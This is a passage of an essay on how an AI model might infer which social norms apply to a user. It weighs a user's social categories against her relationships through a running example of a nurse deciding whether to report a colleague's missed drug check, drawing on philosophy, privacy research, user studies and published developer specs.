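Two later studies varied whether the researchers mentioned Europe. Identifying as British was associated with favouritism either way, but identifying as European was associated with less favouritism only when the researchers had mentioned Europe. If wards and professions work like countries and continents, which is a considerable leap, the ward may influence the nurse all the time, and the profession mainly when something reminds her of it. An incident form with the profession's code printed at the top would remind her. The assistant might too, if her employer provides it and it opens with the hospital's logo. She could take the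 same advice quite differently if she got it on her own phone at home.

In the survey by Borah and colleagues, too, whether people chose to follow a custom depended mainly on the country where the situation took place. Someone who visits a family in another country normally takes off her shoes if they do, whatever she does at home. An assistant with a long memory could easily get this wrong by applying what it has learned about the user's own home.

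### Agreement, separate situations and conflict

The nurse's groups often agree. When nobody is in danger, her profession's code and her ward's norms both call for talking to her friend first, and her parish would probably want the same. The assistant can recommend the conversation without working out which group matters most to her. But it should be careful about treating the agreement as strong evidence, because if the ward and the choir contain the same people, their agreement reflects the opinion of only one group of friends.

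At other times her groups expect different things in different places. People on the ward cope with a bad night by joking about death in ways that would appal her husband's family. She never tells those jokes at Sunday lunch, so she has no conflict to resolve. But an assistant that has learned her sense of humour from the ward chat might bring it into a eulogy she is writing for her husband's aunt. The assistant needs to know who will be listening before it draws on what it knows about how she talks.

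A user faces a real conflict when two groups expect incompatible things from the same act and she can't keep one of them from finding out. Simmel's example was marriage, which puts a person in two families at once. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* describes both outward conflicts between such groups and inward ones, and argues that having to reconcile them can also make people more aware of themselves as individuals. If her parents and her in-laws both insist on Christmas dinner, the conflict is outward, and taking turns might settle it. If she has come to think her own parents are wrong never to discuss money, the conflict is inward, and taking turns won't resolve it.

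Some apparent conflicts have a third option. The nurse could tell her friend that she will report the missed check unless he does so himself by the end of Thursday's shift. If the patient is safe in the meantime, this may satisfy both the code and most of her colleagues. An assistant that considered only whether she should report or keep quiet would miss this option.

When no such option exists, a model may favour one side for reasons unrelated to the user. The models Borah and colleagues tested were most willing to let someone depart from a custom for reasons of taste, style or identity, and least willing for reasons of habit or convenience. The nurse might therefore get one answer if she writes "loyalty is part of who I am" and another if she writes "a report would be a lot of hassle", although both could describe the same reluctance. Borah and colleagues also found that training models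 to follow instructions shifted Llama towards personal preferences and Mistral towards customs.

### Why a combination isn't the sum of its parts

Adding together the norms of each group a user belongs to can produce a norm that nobody holds. For example, nurses should give patients their medicine and daughters should help their sick mothers, which together suggest that a nurse should give her mother the drugs if her mother is admitted to her ward. But the hospital may well want somebody else to do it.

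Put that on an invented scale from −5 for "must not" to +5 for "must". If being a nurse contributes +4 and being the patient's daughter contributes +4, the sum is off the top of the scale, whereas the hospital's real expectation might be −4. The missing piece is what statisticians call an interaction:

norm for nurse and daughter = nurse (+4) + daughter (+4) + interaction (−12) = −4

Working out the −12 requires evidence about people who are both nurses and daughters, not separate studies of each group. By Simmel's argument, such people become scarcer with each group added. Ten yes-or-no categories give 45 pairs, each with a possible interaction, and 1,024 full combinations. A survey of 1,000 people would average fewer than one person per combination.

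Stereotypes don't simply add up either, because people can associate traits with a combination of categories that they associate with neither category alone. *Social Identity Complexity Moderates the Valence and Emergence of Intersectional Stereotypes* reports two experiments in which participants listed traits for people described by two categories at once. Whether new traits emerged for the combination depended partly on how complex the participants' own identities were. These are stereotypes and not norms, but a language model learns from text written by people with such stereotypes.

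There is less evidence from models. In Wang's study of European survey answers, described earlier, adding more detail to a profile than the country's name did not consistently help, though a model that handled combinations well would be expected to benefit. The average effects of country, age and gender that Borah and colleagues measured don't show whether models handle combinations well, because averages can hide interactions. A model might treat age as unimportant in most countries but as decisive for widows in one. An assistant advising a user with an unusual combination of groups would do better to ask what people in her position are expected to do than to calculate it from her groups.

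### Weighing a profession against three messages

Suppose the assistant knows only that the user is a nurse, and puts the odds at 7 to 3 (a 70% chance) that her norm is to report a missed check rather than handle it privately. It then reads three messages in the ward chat, each something like "let's sort this out between ourselves". Suppose each message is three times as likely if the norm is to handle it privately as if the norm is to report it. These numbers are invented.

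If the messages are independent, each one multiplies the odds for private handling by three:

7 : (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 7 : 81, so the chance of reporting is 7/88, or about 8%

Now suppose the three people who wrote them are close friends who had talked it over at lunch. Their messages are really one opinion, so it should count only once:

7 : (3 × 3) = 7 : 9, so the chance of reporting is 7/16, or about 44%

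The truth will usually lie between these. Once one friend has written, the others might back her up whatever the ward's norm is. Say that each later message is 90% likely if the norm is private handling and 75% likely if it is to report. Each then multiplies the odds by only .90 / .75 = 1.2. The odds become 7 to 12.96, and the chance that the norm is to report is about 35%.

So the answer depends less on how many messages there are than on who wrote them. Breiger's table gives a rough way to check how closely the writers are connected. If the three writers share a shift, a lunch table and a choir, the assistant should count their messages as little more than one. A message from a night nurse who barely knows them would add much more, particularly if she wrote it before seeing theirs. Entries in a profile can overlap in the same way. "Nurse", "hospital employee" and "member of a nurses' union"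 mostly describe the same fact.

The calculation also treats the two norms as rivals, although both can apply at once. The assistant can learn a lot about her colleagues from three messages her friends sent, but those messages don't make the regulator any less likely to expect a report, because her friends don't write the code. The assistant would do better to estimate separately what she thinks is right, what the ward expects and what the regulator expects.

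### When a patient may be in danger

The 8% and 44% figures don't include harm to the patient, so the example needs more invented numbers. Suppose the harm to the nurse from reporting against the ward's wishes is 10, serious harm to a patient is 1,000, and there is a 2% chance of serious harm that a report would prevent. The expected harm from keeping quiet is then 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

If there is an 8% chance that the norm is to report, there is a 92% chance that reporting goes against it, which gives reporting an expected loss of 9.2. At 44%, the expected loss is 5.6. Both are well below the expected loss of 20 from keeping the matter between the two of them, so the assistant should advise her to report in either case. If someone has since verified the dose and the chance of harm is only 0.1%, the expected loss from keeping it between them is 1, and a private conversation is better in either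 case.

Some people will reasonably object to weighing a patient's life against an awkward week at work. But anyone who rejects that trade-off has even less reason to use the 8% and 44% figures. The calculation also leaves out later patients, who may be at risk if the friend keeps skipping checks.

The assistant should first ask which drug it was. If it was insulin and nobody has checked the patient since, the nurse should phone the ward now and ask somebody to check the patient's blood sugar, before she considers what her colleagues would want or what to write about her friend. The estimate of the norm is useful afterwards, when she decides how to tell people. If the estimate is 8%, the assistant should warn her that colleagues will probably resent a formal report and suggest that she speak to her friend before he hears about it from a manager. If it is 44%, the assistant should ask her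 how the ward reacted to the last formal report.

### Leaving a group

A profile can include groups that a user is leaving. If the nurse has applied to train as a teacher, she may stop thinking of herself as a nurse months before she resigns. Her regulator will hold her to the code while she is registered, and her friends may expect her discretion even after that.

People who leave a religion are often in a harder position. A man who no longer believes may have parents who still expect him to fast, marry within the faith and raise his children in it. An assistant needs to record both that he has left and that his family hasn't accepted it. If it deletes "Muslim" or "Catholic" from his profile, along with the information about his parents' expectations, it will be of little help when he has to explain to his mother why he isn't coming to the service. If it keeps the entry unchanged, it may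 go on advising him as a believer.

Loustau and colleagues point out that identities differ in how easily people can leave them and in whether others can see them. Someone can leave a climbing club by cancelling her subscription, but she can't so easily leave her family or a nationality that people hear in her accent. The researchers suggest that visible identities, or ones that are hard to leave, may have more effect on how people see one another, and that hidden or chosen ones may have more effect on how people see themselves. They haven't tested this. If it's right, an assistant should expect other people to keep treating someone according to a visible group's norms long after she has left the group and dropped those norms herself.

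It also matters which ties end first. The nurse may give up nursing but keep all her friends from the ward, in which case their opinions still count with her even though her job title has changed. Or she may stay in nursing but lose those friends by reporting one of them, in which case her profile doesn't change, but the ward's approval may have stopped mattering to her.

### Hiding a membership

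A user may follow the norms of a group while hiding that she belongs to it. For example, someone who attends Alcoholics Anonymous might ask an assistant to answer an invitation to drinks after work. Her colleagues expect her to come and buy a round, while Alcoholics Anonymous expects her not to drink. The assistant should take her recovery seriously in deciding what to suggest, but write the message without hinting at it. A reply such as "I can't make it, but have a good time" is enough.

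An assistant that has only guessed at a hidden membership should be more careful still. If it infers from a few searches that a teacher is gay and then opens its advice about a staff party with "as a gay man", it reveals its guess to him and perhaps to anyone who shares his laptop. If it needs the information, it can ask a question it could ask anyone, such as whether there is anything he would rather his colleagues didn't know.

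Simmel's co-ordinates can also identify a person who wants to stay anonymous. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to write an anonymous report of the missed check. The draft might mention that she works nights, left her shift early on Tuesday for choir practice and has known the colleague involved for years. Each detail fits several people on the ward, but she may be the only one who fits all three. The assistant should include only details about the dose, the patient and the check, and tell her that on a small ward even the time of the incident could identify her.

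## Arguments for each basis, and for neither

An assistant might correctly guess from the nurse's religion that she is inclined to forgive her friend, and she might still resent the guess. It might describe her colleagues' opinions accurately after reading messages they never meant it to see. So an assistant might have reasons not to use one kind of evidence even if it predicted her norms better than the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about when people may judge someone by her group. They mostly had employers, police officers and strangers in mind, so applying their arguments to assistants requires further argument.

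### For social categories

The case for starting from a user's social categories can be put like this:

1. An assistant often has to advise someone about whom it knows little except a few social categories.
2. Those categories are evidence of the norms she accepts, or of the norms other people hold her to.
3. Using that evidence does her no wrong.
4. The norms of a large category are public, so people can criticise them, and relying on them exposes none of her friends.
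5. So when an assistant has little else to go on, it should start from her categories.

Critics of premise 1 could say that the assistant can always ask, but it needs some idea of her situation to ask anything useful. "Does your ward report these through the incident system?" is useful only because most hospitals have such a system and most nurses have to use it.

Premise 2 is more plausible for what others expect of her than for what she herself thinks, as the survey studies suggested. Even then, it depends on the category. If she is a registered nurse, she almost certainly has a regulator with a code of conduct, but her being Catholic is little reason to infer that anyone at work expects her to forgive people.

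Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3, that using the evidence does her no wrong. Many people feel that judging someone by group statistics denies them the individual treatment everyone deserves. But if that ruled out all generalisations, it would rule out nearly all inferences. When the nurse says she hates confrontation, the assistant can predict that she will put off talking to her friend only because people who say this usually do. Frederick Schauer defends generalisation along these lines in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics. By that standard, an assistant may use the fact that she is a nurse, but it would treat her badly if it still relied on her job title after months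 of conversations with her.

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Benjamin Eidelson argues instead that we must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and that when we judge her choices, we must not disparage her capacity to make them. The nurse chose her profession but not her age or country of birth, so on this view her profession may deserve more attention than its predictive value alone justifies. If she also volunteered to rewrite the ward's guide to drug checks, that choice deserves even more attention.

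The two standards can conflict. Suppose an assistant uses everything it knows about the nurse and correctly predicts that she will say nothing to the manager. This satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's standard. But if the assistant then helps her plan the rest of the week as though she had already decided to keep quiet, it arguably fails Eidelson's, because it treats her choice as settled by her background while she is still deciding.

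Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Her example in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) is the belief that a customer will tip badly because of his race. Basu thinks this belief wrongs him even if statistics support it and he does tip badly, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. She and Mark Schroeder give an example from a marriage in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019). A recovering alcoholic comes home sober from a reception where somebody spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. He seems to have a complaint against her even before she says anything.

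One answer is that beliefs like these usually rest on poor evidence. Georgi Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that many of the beliefs that seem to wrong people already fail ordinary standards of evidence, so we don't need a special moral standard for belief. A waiter who knows only the statistics can reasonably think that the customer might well tip badly, but not that he will. An assistant could in principle do better than a waiter by keeping an estimate of 70% without ever turning it into a belief, but in practice a saved note that reads "Catholic, forgiving" leaves out the probability and records the trait as a fact.

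It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs in Basu's sense, or stands in the kind of relationship that gives the alcoholic his complaint against his wife. I don't think premise 3 should depend on settling either question.

When assistants assume that users share the majority preference of their social category, the same people get bad advice each time. Suppose 90% of nurses prefer to settle mistakes privately, and every assistant assumes that its user does too. The other 10% would get bad advice whenever they asked about a mistake, whichever assistant they used. If the errors were random, each nurse would get bad advice about one time in ten. Because the errors fall repeatedly on the same nurses, it is more important for the assistant to state its assumption so that they can correct it.

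Premise 4, that category norms are public, holds for a professional code. Anyone can read the American Nurses Association's code, and nurses who find it too demanding can object. But nobody can look up what a model has learned about Spanish Catholics in their late thirties, or dispute it before it affects an answer. Relying on categories brings the benefits of publicity only if the assistant names the norm and its source.

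Relying on categories also protects the privacy of the nurse's friends better than her own. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts, each written so that a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants did only a little better than chance at spotting what a model could infer. When they rewrote a text to hide the attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective, while vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better. The texts were synthetic online comments, and people may be better judges of their own messages. Still, the nurse probably can't hide her categories just by being careful about what she types.

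### For relationships

The case for starting from relationships begins with who enforces a norm:

1. A norm matters to a user largely because other people will respond if she breaks it.
2. Most of the people who will respond are people she knows.
3. What she and they say is specific evidence of how they will respond.
4. An assistant may use that evidence.
5. Their likely response is a reason for or against what she is considering.
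6. So an assistant should look first to her relationships.

The nurse who would check every dose even on a ward full of strangers is a counterexample to premise 1. But she doesn't help the case for categories much, because her job title doesn't show that she would do this.

Premise 2 is true of everyday disapproval, but the heaviest penalties often come from strangers. Her friends can make Thursday's shift miserable, but the regulator can end her career. An assistant that weighed norms by how often people respond to breaches would give the regulator almost no weight.

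Specific evidence (premise 3) can still be wrong, since people overestimate how much their friends agree with them. But the user can check it, which she can't do with category evidence. If the assistant says that her colleagues seem to dislike formal reports, she can recall how they reacted to the last one and say whether that is true.

Premise 4 raises a privacy question, because the nurse's colleagues never agreed to let an assistant study their messages. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this could be wrong even though the nurse can read the chat herself. On her account, the norms about where information may go depend on the setting in which people shared it.

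A defender can reply that people have always described their friends when asking for advice. If the nurse told her sister about the missed check, hardly anyone would accuse her of violating her friend's privacy. But her sister doesn't keep a searchable record or advise many other people at the hospital, as an assistant might. A reasonable compromise would let the assistant use what the nurse tells it about her friend to answer her question, without building a profile of him or reading a whole chat history. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, similarly advises workplace teams to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory.

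Premise 5 is the most dangerous because a close group can shield wrongdoing. People tend to protect their friends from the authorities, so the colleagues who would punish the nurse for reporting may be the ones with something to hide. Suppose four nurses on her shift all skip checks and punish anyone who mentions it. Their behavior is clear evidence of a norm, but if the assistant counts that norm as a reason for her not to report, it helps the group silence her without their having to threaten her.

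The best reply is that the clique's reaction would harm the nurse but does not justify staying silent, and she can reduce that harm. She might ask for a different shift before she reports, or find out whether another colleague has the same worry. If an assistant tells her only that the clique will shun her, it is in effect passing on the clique's threat.

Some users also want to differ from their friends. A student whose friends all drink heavily may ask an assistant how to spend Saturday evening because he can't ask them. If the assistant infers from their habits that he wants a list of bars, it gives him the same suggestion they would have. Here too, knowing about his friends helps the assistant anticipate what he will have to explain to them, but it is poor evidence of what he wants.

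Friends can also help people resist convention. Marilyn Friedman argued in *Feminism and Modern Friendship* (1989) that because people choose their friends, friendship can support values that their families and the communities they grew up in reject. Someone leaving a strict religious community may face pressure from others in her religious category and have only two friends who take her side. An assistant that ignored those friends to protect her independence would overlook the people who make it possible.

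### What users accept

People may accept a guess about what they like more readily than one about who they are close to. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States together rated 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The software sorted the inferences into identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant picked one from each category that stood out, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest.

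People's comfort with the inferences averaged about 4 on a five-point scale, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that people found intrusive averaged 3.17 for comfort when they found them unsurprising and 1.74 when they found them surprising. An assistant might therefore make a guess more acceptable to the nurse by showing what it was based on, though the researchers didn't test that.

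Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them weren't useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others objected when the system inferred a lasting trait from a single request. The nurse might object too if she once asked for help with a reading at a christening and found "Catholic" in her profile a year later.

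Participants responded most restrictively to inferences about their relationships. Their comfort with the platform using these inferences averaged 3.11, compared with 4.17 for inferences about interests. Responses to inferences about identity, the kind closest to a social category, showed no consistent pattern, so the study doesn't establish that people would rather have an assistant rely on their categories than on their relationships. The evidence is also limited because participants rated only 35 relationship inferences in total, and the software had chosen about half of those for their sensitivity.

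Participants' comfort depended more on how an inference was used than on what kind it was. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person. Some participants wanted to approve each action first. So the nurse might welcome advice that takes her friend's temper into account but be angry if an agent used the same knowledge to reschedule her shifts away from him.

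Participants judged inferences about themselves, but nobody asked the friends and relatives who appeared in those inferences. The privacy objection would therefore remain even if every user were happy for an assistant to study their relationships.

### Asking the user

The simplest alternative to both bases is for the assistant to ask the user instead of inferring her norms. The argument is that she knows her norms better than any model can infer them, asking leaves the decision with her, and answering takes her little effort. It is strongest for what she herself thinks is right, since she may be mistaken about what her colleagues expect.

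But questions take up the user's time. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that the nurse wants an informal message to her friend, and that a draft in the wrong tone would waste ten minutes. Guessing would waste 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, so a question that takes half a minute and settles the matter is worth asking. If the wrong tone would take only one minute to fix, guessing would waste 0.3 minutes on average, less than the question would take, so the assistant should just write the draft. It also has no reason to ask about a norm if every plausible answer would lead to the same advice.

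Answering even worthwhile questions takes effort, which adds up. Monteiro and colleagues note that lasting preferences save the effort of reviewing each inference but lose the context that such review respects. They don't settle how to balance the two. They also warn that having to approve every action an agent takes may become an unmanageable burden. People who face too many such requests tend to stop reading them, so their approval means little.

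Some questions are also unwelcome in themselves. If the assistant asks the nurse "Are you religious?", she can tell that it thinks her religion might be relevant to a drug error. It could instead ask "Is there anything about your situation that would make reporting harder?" This lets her bring up her religion, a friendship or a mortgage, or answer however else she likes.

### Following the situation or the role

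An assistant can also avoid choosing between the bases by asking what the situation calls for. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office, and that a comedy-writing assistant should likewise behave differently from a customer-service representative. In their account, people mostly find the appropriate action by completing a pattern, as if answering "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and sanctions keep these patterns in place.

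This suggests an argument for using neither basis. What is appropriate depends mainly on the situation, and an assistant can usually recognise the situation from the request, so it can follow the situation's norms without knowing the user's groups. The argument works well for a condolence letter or a complaint to an airline, where strangers from many backgrounds expect roughly the same thing.

It works less well for the nurse. "A person such as I" still depends on her social categories, and "a situation such as this" still depends on her colleagues, because a missed check on her ward at night may call for a different response from a missed check in general. The assistant has to decide how narrowly to describe the situation. A broad description will miss the local norm, but a narrow one requires the evidence about relationships that the assistant was trying to do without. A theory of what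 people find appropriate also can't show that they are right, since ignoring missed checks would count as appropriate on a ward where everyone ignores them.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the role the AI occupies. Human relationships such as teacher and student or employer and employee have norms about care, hierarchy and exchange, and the paper examines how far these should extend to an AI tutor or an AI therapist. Its "relational norms" are therefore between the user and the assistant, whereas the relationship-based norms discussed so far are between the user and other people.

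Roles can guide how the assistant itself should behave, which neither categories nor friendships can do. A tutor may correct the nurse's dosage arithmetic without being asked, while a tool that formats her rota probably shouldn't comment on her friendships. But a general-purpose assistant may edit her CV and, an hour later, listen to her cry about work, and it isn't obvious when one role ends and the other begins. Earp and colleagues also consider how far human roles fit a system that doesn't get tired and may have no conscious experience. An assistant can listen to the same complaint about the ward every night for a year, whereas a human confidant who is sick of hearing it will eventually say so, which sometimes pushes people to act.

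### Keeping a fixed minimum

A fixed minimum would limit what any group's norms can justify. The argument is that (1) a group may set norms for its own members but can't waive outsiders' protections, and (2) an assistant can recognise some serious harms whatever group its user belongs to, so (3) it should refuse to help cause those harms, whoever approves of them. For example, loyalty on the ward would not justify helping the nurse falsify a patient's chart.

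OpenAI already uses a structure of this kind. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a top level of authority, called Root, for rules that nobody can override in any conversation. In the *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its published rules, the equivalent rules were mostly prohibitions on matters such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm to people.

A minimum that is short enough for nearly everyone to accept leaves most questions unanswered. It doesn't settle how much to spend on a wedding present, or whether the nurse should file a formal report once the patient is safe. If the developer adds rules to cover such cases, the minimum gradually becomes one company's view of good manners, applied to people in countries where the company has consulted no one. A fixed rule against discussing falsified charts might also lead an assistant to turn away a nurse who has found one and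 wants to know what to do. So a fixed minimum seems useful as a limit on the other approaches but inadequate as a replacement for them.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version tells models to follow relevant social norms by default and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), treats following social and professional norms as part of acting with care. For the nurse, the relevant norms could be the code, the ward's habit, or both.

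The rules on personal context are more specific. According to KIberblick, a model shouldn't use information about a user just because it has it. It should distinguish what she said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

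These rules would help with several of the problems above. Asking only when a mistake would be serious limits the number of questions, and separating inferences from statements would stop "her name sounds Catholic" from turning into "she is Catholic". The Spec also applies contextual integrity to what a model writes. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal this.

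OpenAI also warns models against deciding a user's values for her. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how a model undermines a user's agency when it privately decides what she "really" wants. The model may point out that she could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This is close to Eidelson's second condition, and it applies equally whether the model bases its prediction on her social categories or on her friends.

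The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement and character than OpenAI's Spec does. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast, describing the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the goals and unstated standards behind a request, to read it neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It also asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It gives specific guidance on one social category, age, which Claude should not assume from inconclusive evidence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a short list of limits that no instruction can override.

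Neither company tells its models whether to prefer the norms of a user's social categories or those of their relationships. Both companies' documents describe how the models are meant to behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples give little guidance in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to be one of these, because hardly anybody would want the draft to mention the pregnancy. A harder case would be a nurse who told her assistant last month, while worrying about a friend, that he had been drinking before shifts. Now she asks for help reporting a check he missed and doesn't mention the drinking. The drinking could matter a great deal to patients, but she shared it for a different purpose, and he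 never agreed to share it. The assistant could privately remind her of it and ask whether she has seen anything herself that the manager should know, but leave it out of the draft unless she decides to include it.
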